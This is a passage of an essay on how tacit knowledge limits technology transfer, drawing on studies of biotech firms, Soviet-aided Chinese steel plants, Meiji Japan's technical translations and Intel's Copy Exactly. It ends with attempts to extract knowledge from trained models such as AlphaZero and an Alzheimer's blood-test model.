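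Szulanski counts a poor relationship as a knowledge barrier because knowledge flows through the relationship. But a poor relationship could equally be a motivational barrier, as it was among the British laser laboratories that avoided one another because they were competing. His results also don't separate tacit from explicit knowledge. For example, a unit can lack absorptive capacity because its staff never learned statistics found in any textbook. Causal ambiguity is closer to tacit knowledge and includes cases like the Fogbank impurity, whose importance the original makers had not recognised.

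He also had doubts about measuring difficulty by cost. A company can't tell how much difficulty added to the cost of a transfer unless it knows what the same transfer would have cost without any, and companies rarely know that. This is a fair criticism of Teece's average, which can't be split into the cost of a smooth transfer and the extra cost of difficulties.

### Biotechnology firms and their scientists

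When a technology comes straight out of university research, as biotechnology did, the first firms have no existing factory to copy. In *Intellectual Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises*, Zucker, Darby and Brewer compared where American biotechnology firms started with where "star" scientists worked, meaning the researchers who had published the most discoveries of genetic sequences. As Brewer told Newswise, "the firms grew where the scientists were located."

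Great universities are likely to produce and recruit stars, so the pattern might have reflected the universities instead. The researchers checked this with Poisson regression, a method for explaining counts. In simplified form, if λ is the expected number of new firms in an area,

log λ = β₀ + β₁ (stars) + β₂ (universities) + β₃ (venture capital firms) + …

With the other factors held fixed, star scientists had an effect separate from that of the universities. Once the regression included the measures of scientific talent, areas with more venture capital firms were less likely to see new biotechnology firms, so a lack of money was evidently not what limited the creation of these firms.

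Where firms locate suggests that they rely on tacit knowledge, because scientific papers are available everywhere. If reading them had been enough, investors could have started firms wherever land and labour were cheap. Firms would cluster near the discoverers if people needed to work alongside someone who already had the techniques. The discoverers could then profit from their knowledge without keeping it secret, because few other people could use it, which Zucker and colleagues call "natural excludability".

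Other explanations would produce the same map. A professor who starts a firm may want to keep a university post and a house in the same town. A star scientist's name helps a firm raise money, and the star's department trains graduates whom firms want to hire. Firms may also attract scientists, which would reverse cause and effect. Or new firms may simply appear where many firms already exist. *Fundamentals or Population Dynamics and the Geographic Distribution of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises* tests that last idea and concludes that resources such as scientific talent better predict when and where new firms appear.

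Zucker, Darby and Jeff Armstrong later tried to separate some of these explanations. In a study of Californian biotechnology, they traced the benefits that firms got from nearby universities to particular stars who worked with those firms. Firms that were merely close to a star seemed to benefit little. That counts against explanations based on local graduates, who would have helped every firm in the area. But the finding doesn't show that the stars' knowledge was tacit, since a star could also bring unpublished results or a reputation that impressed investors.

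The advantage may also be temporary. Zucker and colleagues describe the stars as scarce and immobile "at least early in the process", and Zucker, Darby and Armstrong limit their claim in *Commercializing Knowledge* to the period after a scientific breakthrough. As more people learn a technique, a firm can hire someone competent without going to its inventor. So the barrier is highest when a discovery is new, which is also when being first is most valuable.

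### Steel plants with and without Soviet training

The best comparison of equipment with training comes from Soviet aid to China. In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build large industrial sites known as the 156 Projects. They included 304 steel plants, each meant to duplicate a Soviet plant. Each was to receive Soviet equipment, with its blueprints, and about three years of training from Soviet experts. The programme ran late, and in July 1960, after a political quarrel with China, the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. By then 98 plants had received equipment and training, 91 had received equipment alone, and 115 had received neither and kept using older Chinese equipment.

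In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li (2026) tracked these plants over forty years. They argue that luck largely decided which plants received equipment and training. Three plants, in Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, were supposed to copy the same Soviet blast furnace plant. A fire in the Soviet Union destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan. The experts set out late, partly because their translators were slow to learn Chinese. By the time they were called home, they had trained workers only in Baotou. The American economist Gardner Clark visited all three plants in the early 1960s. He admired the quality control at Baotou, but at Tangshan he found modern equipment, a great deal of scrap and workers "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking".

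The two economists support this account with statistics. Before the transfers, the three groups of plants had similar output, staff and equipment, and their output was growing at similar rates. Afterwards the government didn't favour any group with extra materials or loans. Giorcelli and Li estimate, in simplified form,

log(output) = plant effect + year effect + β(τ) × equipment + γ(τ) × training

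where τ is the number of years since the plant received its transfer or should have received it. The term β(τ) compares plants that got only equipment with plants that got nothing, and γ(τ) is the additional effect of training.

| Comparison | After 2 years | After 7 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment alone, compared with neither | No significant difference | 12.0% more steel | Advantage fading out | No significant difference |
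| Equipment and training, compared with equipment alone | 7.9% more steel | Between the 2-year and 20-year figures | 19.1% more steel | 48.7% more steel |

In their first two years, the untrained plants produced no more than plants with old Chinese equipment, so they seem to have spent that time learning to use the new equipment. Like the Hungarian operators of the lamp machine, they had the right hardware but struggled to benefit from it. They did improve by themselves, so training wasn't essential. The trained plants produced more than the untrained ones without using more workers, coke or iron.

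The gap between the trained and untrained plants widened for forty years. If training had only shortened the practice time, the untrained plants should eventually have caught up. The Soviet equipment was obsolete by the late 1960s, and the trained plants were much more likely to replace it with newer types of furnace and to adopt a new way of making steel with oxygen. The Soviet experts had encouraged the trained plants to set up research laboratories, and these plants later opened their own schools for technicians. P measures the time to a first reliable result, so it does not include the further advantage of knowing how to improve the process.

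Giorcelli and Li found a similar pattern outside steel. Across all the industries in the programme, firms that had received training produced 41.5 per cent more value added (the value of their output minus bought-in materials) in 1985 than firms that had received only equipment. Suppliers and customers of the trained steel plants also produced about 20 per cent more than those of plants that had received only equipment, perhaps because the trained plants offered them courses.

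These results show convincingly that equipment and blueprints were not enough, but they are weaker evidence that the missing knowledge was tacit. The Soviet experts taught engineers mathematics, physics and chemistry, and taught supervisors statistics and planning, all of which is in books. One of their improvements, a sampling method, cut the time needed to check molten iron's composition from 50 minutes to two. A good manual could have explained that method, though perhaps not how to judge a furnace from the sound it made. Fewer than 35 per cent of engineering and technical staff in Chinese factories in 1957 had studied beyond a technical middle school, so a lot of explicit knowledge was missing too.

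China's isolation probably made the effect last longer. Until 1978 the untrained plants could hardly hire foreign engineers or buy Western equipment, and because they were state-owned, they were in no danger of closing. A company with the same problem today would look for consultants within months. The study also doesn't show what training would have achieved without the new equipment, because no plant received training alone.

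### Separating skill from permits and suppliers

Managers who open a factory abroad often blame a shortage of skill for delays that have several causes. In July 2023 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced that production at its first factory in Arizona would slip from 2024 to 2025. Its chairman, Mark Liu, said there were too few skilled workers to install the equipment, and the company sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help. In January 2025 Liu's successor, C. C. Wei, complained about American permits and said that building took at least twice as long as in Taiwan.

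The factory began production in the last quarter of 2024. That October, Rick Cassidy, who ran TSMC's American business, said that the share of usable chips in its early production was about four percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan. The company had therefore successfully moved a very demanding process, using staff from Taiwan and Americans it had trained there. The shortage that Liu described concerned installing the equipment, and the company would have needed the permits however skilled its workers were.

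The test of having an expert work at the learner's bench can also separate these causes in a factory. Permits, construction and unreliable suppliers would delay an experienced team as much as beginners, so any extra time beginners need at the same site is due to what they don't yet know or can't yet do. Some of that is a lack of ordinary education, which a company could rule out by first giving the beginners every available document and classroom course.

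None of the studies of firms and factories made that comparison. The study of Chinese steel plants would have come close if some plants had received the Soviet textbooks and lectures but no time with the experts at the furnaces.

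## How tacit knowledge gets written down or built into equipment

Factories can do without a teacher for techniques like the Soviet experts' quick way of sampling molten iron once somebody writes a good manual or sells an instrument that does the job. Collins describes four ways a difficult procedure becomes routine.

Personal contact is the simplest way to pass on tacit knowledge, and it deals with concealed knowledge, mismatched salience and ostensive knowledge. Researchers who find out why a procedure works can also write down a step that nobody had noticed, as the two American cancer laboratories did with their stirring. This doesn't always happen, and Collins gives the making of old Italian violins as an example. A skill can spread while it is still tacit, because people pick it up from one another as children pick up a language. Eventually enough people have it that a beginner can easily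 find a teacher. Finally, somebody can package the procedure in "turnkey" equipment that people without the skill can use. Collins thought the sapphire measurement was already heading that way in 2001.

These routes shorten the practice time, P, by very different amounts. Contact helps only those who visit, and each new group has to arrange its own visit. A written explanation costs almost nothing to copy, but its readers may still have to practise. Equipment can remove most of the practice for everyone who buys it.

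### From golden hands to a machine

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which Kary Mullis invented in the 1980s, copies a chosen stretch of DNA many times, so that biologists can study samples that would otherwise be too small. According to Dennis, each laboratory at first depended on one technician with "golden hands", whose training and experience made the reaction work. Over time the technique became standard, and manufacturers built it into a machine. Its users need training on the machine in their own laboratory, but they don't need to have studied with Mullis. Building a skill into a device or kit, so that buyers no longer need the skill themselves, is called black-boxing.

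Langlois (2000), in *Knowledge, Consumption, and Endogenous Growth*, argues that knowledge can pass from its creator into a machine or an organisation's habits without anyone codifying it. An engineer can black-box a skill by adjusting a prototype until it works reliably and then manufacturing copies, even if the engineer could not explain every adjustment. The manufacturer still has to go through trial and error, but only once, whereas previously every laboratory had to.

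People who buy the machine can do less than the technician could. They can run the standard procedure, but those who have only learned to operate the machine may not know what to do with an unusual sample or a puzzling failure. They also depend on the manufacturer, since owning the machine doesn't teach them to build another. Laboratory robots are an attempt to build skill into equipment for work that varies more from day to day.

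Dennis makes the same point about particle accelerators. Cyclotrons once depended on the inventor's students, but a company can now buy a synchrotron, a more sophisticated accelerator, for industrial uses such as making computer chips. Manufacturers will only build tacit knowledge into equipment if they expect enough customers. Thousands of laboratories wanted to copy DNA, but very few have wanted to measure how long a sapphire crystal rings.

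### The argument that codification is a matter of cost

Economists have argued about how much tacit knowledge people could write down if they had enough reason to. Cowan and Foray (1997), in *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, divide codification into building a model, creating a language and writing messages in it. In cooking, the model is an understanding of which ingredients and steps matter, the language includes words like "simmer", and the message is the recipe. Codification can fail at any of these stages. The makers of Fogbank had no model that included the impurity. The Glasgow physicists knew grease mattered but had no words for the right amount.

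Three years later, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) offered a "skeptical economist's guide" to the subject in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, complaining that economists had started to call all unwritten knowledge tacit, as if nobody could write it down. Their argument, which Kimble sets out in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, depends on the idea of a codebook, an authorised dictionary that people use to write and interpret messages. If a group has recorded its knowledge and refers to the record, it has a codebook and the knowledge is already codified. Knowledge that nobody could ever articulate is at the other extreme. Cowan and colleagues set this aside as "not very interesting", since nobody has to decide whether to codify it.

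That leaves knowledge that people could articulate but apparently haven't. Sometimes the group has a codebook but knows it so well that nobody opens it, and the economists Cowan and colleagues call such a codebook "displaced". Physicists who all learned from the same textbook may never mention it unless they have a dispute or someone's memory fails, so a visiting sociologist could easily conclude that they work by unspoken intuition. Cowan and colleagues think many studies claiming to show the importance of tacit knowledge made this mistake.

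In other cases nobody has written a codebook. If everyone in the group agrees about what they are doing, they have little reason to write one. If they disagree, an organisation with authority over them can settle the matter and issue rules. Without such an authority, people tend to follow a guru. Cowan and colleagues therefore argue that whether people codify their knowledge depends on the costs and benefits they expect.

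Their reasoning can be illustrated with a simple inequality. Suppose a manual costs F to create and m a year to keep up to date, and saves s for each newcomer who uses it. If n newcomers arrive each year and the technique stays in use for T years, the manual is worth writing when

n s T > F + m T

For example, a manual that costs £100,000 to create and £10,000 a year to maintain might save £5,000 per newcomer. With ten newcomers a year, it would pay for itself in two and a half years. With only two a year, the savings would just cover the maintenance, so the manual would never pay for itself. Even with ten a year, it would not pay for itself if the technique became obsolete after two years.

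Keeping written knowledge up to date can be a large part of its cost. Kimble points out that somebody has to reconcile the terms in new material with the old ones, and that this is hardest in a new activity whose vocabulary has not settled. He also cites the economists Patrick Cohendet and Edward Steinmueller, who expect increasing returns from a codebook for a stable physical process but are less optimistic about organisational skills, which depend on constantly changing relationships. A company may also avoid writing a manual because rivals could use it.

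Cowan and colleagues' argument applies best to what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, particularly concealed knowledge and mismatched salience. A displaced codebook is a good example of mismatched salience, since the experts have forgotten that newcomers haven't read it. Cost can also explain why some ostensive knowledge hasn't been put into words, because a new tool may make a description possible. Bartholomaei (2005), in *To Know is to Be*, discusses Polanyi's example of recognising a face. Few people can say how they recognise somebody, but a witness can help the police reconstruct a face by choosing among pictures of noses and mouths.

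The argument is less helpful for unrecognised knowledge. The early laser builders could not have decided to write down the correct length of the electrical lead, however much they were offered, because they didn't know it mattered. They would first have had to discover this, at a cost nobody could have estimated in advance. The laser also seems a poor example of a displaced codebook, since its builders did not fully understand it.

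### Codes and the people who read them

Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, criticized Cowan and colleagues on three points. They insisted on separating knowledge about the world from skill, much as Ryle had done. They doubted that people can often write down a whole body of knowledge without losing some of its original character. They also rejected what they saw as an assumption that codification is always progress. They concluded that Cowan and colleagues' definitions had little practical use for innovation policy or for companies trying to manage what their staff know.

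An organisation can lose important knowledge if it writes down how it thinks people do their jobs rather than how they actually do them. Kimble describes research by John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid at Xerox, the photocopier company. Xerox's early attempts to manage knowledge concentrated on the official account of the work and ignored what employees had learned in practice, which later turned out to be vital. Cowan and colleagues acknowledge that codification can also do harm by tying an organisation to old ideas.

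Duguid also objected to the idea of a codebook. A codebook explains a message, but it is itself a message, so it must either explain itself, which is circular, or depend on another codebook, which has the same problem. The objection resembles Ryle's regress. In practice, readers stop the regress by relying on what they already know how to do.

Langlois gives several examples of how much tacit knowledge readers need to use a text. Anybody can print Chinese characters, but learning to read them takes years. A textbook can't teach Chinese by itself, and much of it consists of instructions to go away and practise. He also doubts that the number of documents in a society is a good measure of its codified knowledge. James Joyce's *Ulysses* has far more words than the children's book *Where the Wild Things Are*, but its readers also need far more tacit knowledge. Basketball players who know each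 other's game well can carry out a complicated move with almost no signals, so a team that has to explain everything may know less.

Nightingale (2003), in *If Nelson and Winter are only half right about tacit knowledge*, draws on biology and the philosopher John Searle to attack the division between tacit and codified knowledge. Searle argued that people understand even simple sentences only because of background abilities that they don't put into words. Someone told to "cut the grass" fetches a mower and someone told to "cut the cake" fetches a knife, although "cut" has the same literal meaning in both. A more detailed instruction would add more words that the listener needed background abilities to understand. Nightingale thinks brain research can give Polanyi's vague idea of tacit knowledge a rigorous basis.

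These criticisms apply mainly to somatic skill and to collective tacit knowledge, which includes much of the ability to read a language and understand what its users mean. They don't show that any particular unwritten technique must stay unwritten. Langlois thinks some part of all knowledge must remain tacit, but he calls the economists' classification "extremely valuable" and agrees that incentives influence how much people codify.

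The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Cowan and colleagues accept that interpreting a code takes knowledge that not everyone has. According to Kimble, they allow that something codified for one person may be tacit for another and incomprehensible to a third. The cost of codification should therefore include the cost of training people to use the result. This training may cost little if the readers are already experts in a related technique, but if they aren't, even a perfect manual could leave most of P in place.

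Neither side offered much evidence about how long such training takes. Bartholomaei noted in 2005 that researchers had barely begun to apply the economists' classification to real cases, and that it doesn't cover how communities pass on tacit knowledge without codifying it.

### Technical books in Meiji Japan

*Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025) tests whether industries in Meiji Japan (1868–1912) grew faster once people could read about the new technologies in Japanese.

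They first searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages. In 1870, 84 per cent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic. There were also few in Japanese at the time, but by 1890 Japanese had more than any language except English and French.

Japan had no words for things like the telegraph, so translators had to agree on a new word for each before they could write about them in Japanese. After American warships arrived in 1853, the government set up an Institute of Barbarian Books to produce English-Japanese dictionaries. Its translators built technical terms out of Chinese characters that educated Japanese already knew. The word for telegraph, *denshin*, combines the characters for "electric" and "message". A small dictionary appeared in 1862 and a much larger one in 1871. The number of new Japanese words rose from about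 100 to more than 1,000 a year.

The government also paid for much of the translation. Juhász and colleagues found that 74 per cent of the people they could identify as translators of technical books between 1870 and 1885 were government employees. Private translators had little prospect of profit because competitors could paraphrase their work and sell it. The Japanese had translated only 8 Western technical books between 1500 and 1860, but by 1900 they had translated 608. The total number of technical books in Japanese had been doubling every 44 years, and it began to double every 8.

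Manufactured goods' share of Japan's exports began to grow soon afterwards. It had been about a quarter from 1868 to 1883, with no sign of an upward trend, then rose steadily until 1896 and settled at around 60 per cent. Many other things could have caused this, so Juhász and colleagues compared industries that had a lot to learn from British technology with those that had little.

They measured this by comparing the words in each industry's technical manuals with the words in summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. If **a** is a list of word frequencies in the manuals and **b** is the same list for the patents, then

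relevance = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The result is close to 1 if the two sets of texts use the same words in similar proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common. Textiles scored high and charcoal scored low. Because the measure uses only English-language manuals and British patents, it doesn't depend on which books the Japanese chose to translate. The researchers then estimated, in simplified form,

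export growth of an industry = constant + β × relevance

for Japan and for other regions between 1880 and 1910. Their trade data covered 37 regions in all.

In Japan, if an industry's relevance was one standard deviation higher, its exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster and its productivity grew 1.2 percentage points a year faster. The export figure is very large, though fast percentage growth is easier for an industry that starts with almost no exports.

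| Where and when | Relationship between relevance and industry growth |
|---|---|
| Japan before about 1890 | No positive effect, as in other Asian regions |
| Japan after about 1890 | Positive |
| Regions speaking English, French, German or Italian | Positive but smaller than in Japan |
| Other regions, on average | No similar effect |

The timing is good evidence that the books mattered. Japan opened to trade in 1858 and had carried out many of its major reforms by 1875, including banking, postal and military reform, so those reforms alone don't easily explain a change that began in the 1880s. But Japan was also educating more people, and the pupils of its new schools and universities were reaching working age around the time the books appeared. British machinery makers may also have helped their buyers, and that help would have gone mostly to the industries that scored high on relevance.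 The comparison between industries can't fully separate these influences from the effect of the books.

Juhász and colleagues suggest that access to written technical knowledge was necessary but not sufficient for industrialisation. They say that countries also need to invest in tacit knowledge, such as the hand movements a master spinner used to demonstrate a machine, which nobody could completely describe. Japan made that investment too, and its hiring of foreigners had already peaked by about 1875, so the study doesn't test what books can do without teachers. The Chinese steel plants that had blueprints but no training, and fell behind, are closer to a test of that.

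Early mechanical cotton spinning in Japan relied on both texts and practical training. Ishikawa Masatatsu, an adviser to a local lord, learned about mechanical spinning from an English book. He could read Dutch but not English, and translating the book into Dutch took a year. Japan's first cotton mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord had hired him. Better dictionaries would have shortened the understanding time, U. Later mills had translated material, much of it from the catalogues and instructions of the British machine maker Platt Brothers. Several of the large mills also founded schools to teach their workers to spin, and used the books as part of the training.

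### Copying a factory exactly

Intel, the American chip maker, found a way to transfer a manufacturing process without first working out which details matter. The company develops a new process in one factory and moves it to others for large-scale production. In earlier transfers, engineers at the receiving factory often tried to improve the equipment or adjust the process to suit their site. The proportion of usable chips could drop after a transfer and take a long time to recover. Intel responded with a method called Copy Exactly, which it adopted widely in the 1990s. The new factory copies everything that might affect the process unless this is physically impossible or a change has an overwhelming advantage.

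Intel copies equipment, settings, materials, suppliers and operating procedures from the factory where a process already works to the new one, down to details as small as the dimensions of a pipe. Engineers then compare measurements at successive stages: what goes into each machine, how the machine behaves, what it does to the silicon wafer and how the finished chips perform. If the two factories differ at any stage, the engineers look for the cause. They are not supposed to compensate by adjusting something else, because that would hide the original difference and could cause a new one later. Intel also trains staff from the new factory at the original one, so the method doesn't rely on documents alone.

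The alternative to Copy Exactly would be to learn which details can safely vary. A process with 500 adjustable details has 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs that might affect each other, and testing them all would take far longer than copying the details. Copy Exactly transfers the details that matter without anyone learning which they are. The TEA laser builders benefited in the same way, on a small scale, when they unknowingly copied an electrical lead of the right length.

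The method is costly, partly because a new factory may have to buy an older or more expensive machine from a particular supplier to match the original factory's. The new factory copies the original's inefficiencies along with its strengths. Engineers who think of an improvement have to get it approved and then introduce it at every matching factory, which is slower than trying it on their own production line. The method also discourages local experiments that might teach them why the process works.

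Copying a process exactly requires a working original and full access to it. A rival trying to imitate Intel has neither, and the NNSA had no working plant to copy when it set out to make Fogbank again. Even a careful reconstruction of the old equipment could have failed, because it might not have restored the missing impurity. To copy the process exactly, the engineers would have had to match properties of the ingredients that nobody was measuring.

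### What determines the speed

Demand strongly affects how soon a technique becomes easy for outsiders, because someone has to pay for the manual or the machine before most of its users benefit. PCR had enough potential buyers to attract manufacturers. In Japan, many people would benefit from technical books, but private translators couldn't collect enough of the benefit, so the government paid for the translations. A technique that only a few laboratories want may depend on personal teaching for decades, even if its experts could explain it.

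Money does less to get a technique written down or built into equipment while the technique is still changing. The weapons designer gave up on his textbook, though readers needed it, because he couldn't finish a chapter that would stay correct. Manufacturers face a similar risk when they design a machine around a method that users may soon abandon. These changes delay codification most in a new field, where people are also most eager to learn and experienced teachers are scarce.

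Knowledge of which variables matter is harder to buy than a translation or a training course. Longer or better-written instructions would not have helped the cancer laboratories until they found that stirring mattered. In such cases, a better theory could shorten P as well as U by identifying the few conditions that matter, so that manual writers would know what to include and machine designers would know what to control. It would save less time where the remaining difficulty was a hand movement that each user still had to practise.

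## What people can learn from the inside of a trained model

A model trained on enough data may have picked up which few conditions matter in a process, knowledge that money alone can't easily buy. To learn this from the model, people have to extract it from the network. It can come out in several forms, and the form largely determines how much practice they still need.

| Form | What the user receives | What the user may still have to learn |
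|---|---|---|
| Fact or mechanism | A statement of what matters, or why | How to act on it with the materials at hand |
| Prediction rule | A formula that turns measurements into a forecast | How to take the measurements consistently |
| Design | A description of a finished object | How to make the object |
| Procedure | A list of steps | Very little if a computer runs them, possibly a lot if people carry them out by hand |
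| Perceptual or strategic skill | Examples of good judgement | The judgement itself, by practising on the examples |

Facts vary the most in how much work they leave to the user. The new Fogbank plant already had equipment and staff, so one sentence about the impurity would have saved it much of its trouble. The Western physicists working on sapphire could have read in a book that grease mattered, but they would still have had to learn how much to use. Designs can also leave a lot of work. For example, the British laboratory could not machine the electrodes for its laser.

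### Finding new ideas in a chess program

The clearest attempt to extract a skill from a network and teach it to people comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for ideas that human players lacked.

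AlphaZero combines a neural network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search that explores how the game might continue. Inside the network, each position becomes a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, v. Multiplying the activations by these weights and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. They were interested in concepts behind plans, so they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rated lower. In simplified form, they looked for the v that would

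minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t moves into the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is the list at the same point in a worse one. Keeping the sum small makes most of the weights zero, which removes irrelevant information. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece.

To find advanced ideas, the researchers took positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale of chess strength, so it would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the weaker. This produced many candidates, but some described ideas that players already knew and others applied to only one position.

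To check whether a concept could be taught, the researchers collected positions that called for it, which they named prototypes. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained this student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts. In the examples the paper reports, the student learned much faster from prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

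The researchers tested for novelty by trying to rebuild each v from patterns in the network's activations. They did this once with patterns from grandmasters' games and once with patterns from AlphaZero's own games:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this figure was positive for every number of patterns they tried. The test removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both tests. However, grandmasters may know of a plan and avoid it, so an idea missing from a sample of their games is not necessarily unknown to them.

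### Teaching the ideas to four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried to solve the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's best continuations, and finally tried new puzzles that involved the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

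| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, provoking a black pawn to advance and attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences, which let AlphaZero give up its queen for two less valuable pieces a few moves later and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

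The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error (roughly, how far chance might shift the average) of 0.12, which seems too small. The standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.3, given eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles. A gain of 0.85 would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure implies.

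The experiment also had no control group for the grandmasters, although the student network had a comparison course of random positions. The grandmasters may have learned only that the answers in this study tended to be surprising, and started looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players of this standard, who routinely look for non-obvious moves. A larger study could settle this by giving some grandmasters the same number of AlphaZero's positions with no concept in common. The researchers describe their result as a proof of concept.

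### Examples in place of statements

The researchers never told the grandmasters what the concepts were. Their method doesn't produce written descriptions, and they suspect that a truly new concept might need a new word. They tried to describe some of the concepts in their paper, but one description, "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", would do little to help anyone play better. Ryle's weak chess player got just as little from memorising maxims. Players can see from the puzzles when to apply an idea, but they have to work out for themselves what it is.

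The grandmasters therefore seem to have learned a skill without anyone putting it into words, much as people learn ostensive knowledge from a demonstration. But they did not have to visit anyone, because the positions and moves are explicit knowledge. Schut and colleagues have published all the puzzles they used, so other players can study them too.

This works well in chess because a diagram and a list of moves record everything that happened on the board. A similar record of the sapphire experiment would have been much less complete, since a photograph of a clamp does not show how it feels to tighten it correctly. Teaching by printed example is probably harder when the skill involves handling materials.

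Even in chess, the grandmasters needed practice, and after studying the examples they still missed just over half of the new puzzles. The researchers gave them a fixed amount of time, and think more time, or a chance to try out moves against AlphaZero, might have helped. They chose elite players because they expected only people at the limits of human knowledge could learn these ideas. Weaker players might need a different kind of teaching, just as recipients with little relevant experience struggled in Szulanski's study of companies. The chess study did not test whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas or used them in competitive games.

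### A claim about Alzheimer's disease

Interpretability work on a medical model has produced a result that is much easier to state. Prima Mente, a neuroscience company, trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA sequences and methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Some of this DNA came from fragments that dying cells release into the blood. With a classifier added on top, Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample, but the company did not know which signals the model was using.

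Prima Mente needed to know because it had thousands of possible markers and limited laboratory time to test them. It brought in Goodfire, an interpretability company, whose paper *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes the work. Goodfire's researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into simpler features, and traced which features drove the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly related to the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, as earlier research suggested.

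They then tried to do without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They kept the 11 that proved useful in at least 90 of 100 resampled versions of their data, and combined them by logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₁x₁₁

where p is the estimated probability that a person has Alzheimer's disease and each x is one of the measurements. They fitted this rule to data from 81 people and tested it on 25 people from a different study. The table gives the results as AUROC, which is the chance that the rule gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen person without the disease. Guessing would score 0.5.

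| Information used | AUROC in the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

With only 25 people, the intervals overlap so much that fragment length may not be better than methylation. Goodfire also warns that fragment length could reflect how researchers collected the samples instead of the disease. The combined rule failed to detect Parkinson's disease, which is some evidence that it isn't just detecting brain disease in general.

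The idea was less new than the title suggests. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research*, a review from August 2025, mentions earlier work that had already found different fragmentation patterns in people with Alzheimer's disease. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* independently supports the idea. That study examined blood DNA from 1,446 people and used fragmentation patterns to detect Alzheimer's disease in a group of 645. It also found that the patterns changed with age and in vascular and inflammatory disease, so a useful test would have to distinguish between these causes. Goodfire's analysis is best seen as a way to choose one signal worth testing from thousands of possible ones.

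### What has happened to the claim since

Goodfire published the finding on 28 January 2026 and said that validation in larger groups was under way. Its *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* describes the markers as "undergoing experimental validation" and promises a publication. More than ten months after the announcement, no validation results appear to have come out.

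Prima Mente also sponsors SANDBOX, a British study of ways to diagnose dementia earlier. According to GEN, a biotechnology magazine, the study uses Pleiades at 15 sites. SANDBOX doesn't directly test the claim about fragment length. The Health Research Authority's *Project SANDBOX* records a favourable ethics opinion on 26 March 2025, ten months before Goodfire's announcement. Its summary mentions "epigenetic markers" but not fragment length.

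SANDBOX shows how slowly clinical evidence can arrive. Sussex Partnership's *Groundbreaking research study into earlier diagnosis of dementia opens in Sussex* (2026) announced the opening of one site in January, nearly ten months after the ethics opinion. NHS Lothian's *SANDBOX* gives September 2026 as the start date in Edinburgh and describes the site as still in setup. Each participant there will take part for a year, so none can finish before September 2027. A new trial designed to test fragment length would face similar delays.

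None of this waiting is evidence of missing tacit knowledge. Anyone in the field could understand the claim as soon as Goodfire published it, and a laboratory that already sequences DNA from blood could calculate the 11 measurements. Most of the remaining time counts as U, the understanding time, because researchers still have to find out whether the claim is true. If it is, the practice time may be short, because laboratories would mainly have to learn to collect and process blood consistently enough for the same rule to work in all of them.

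### An algorithm taken from a model of blood cells

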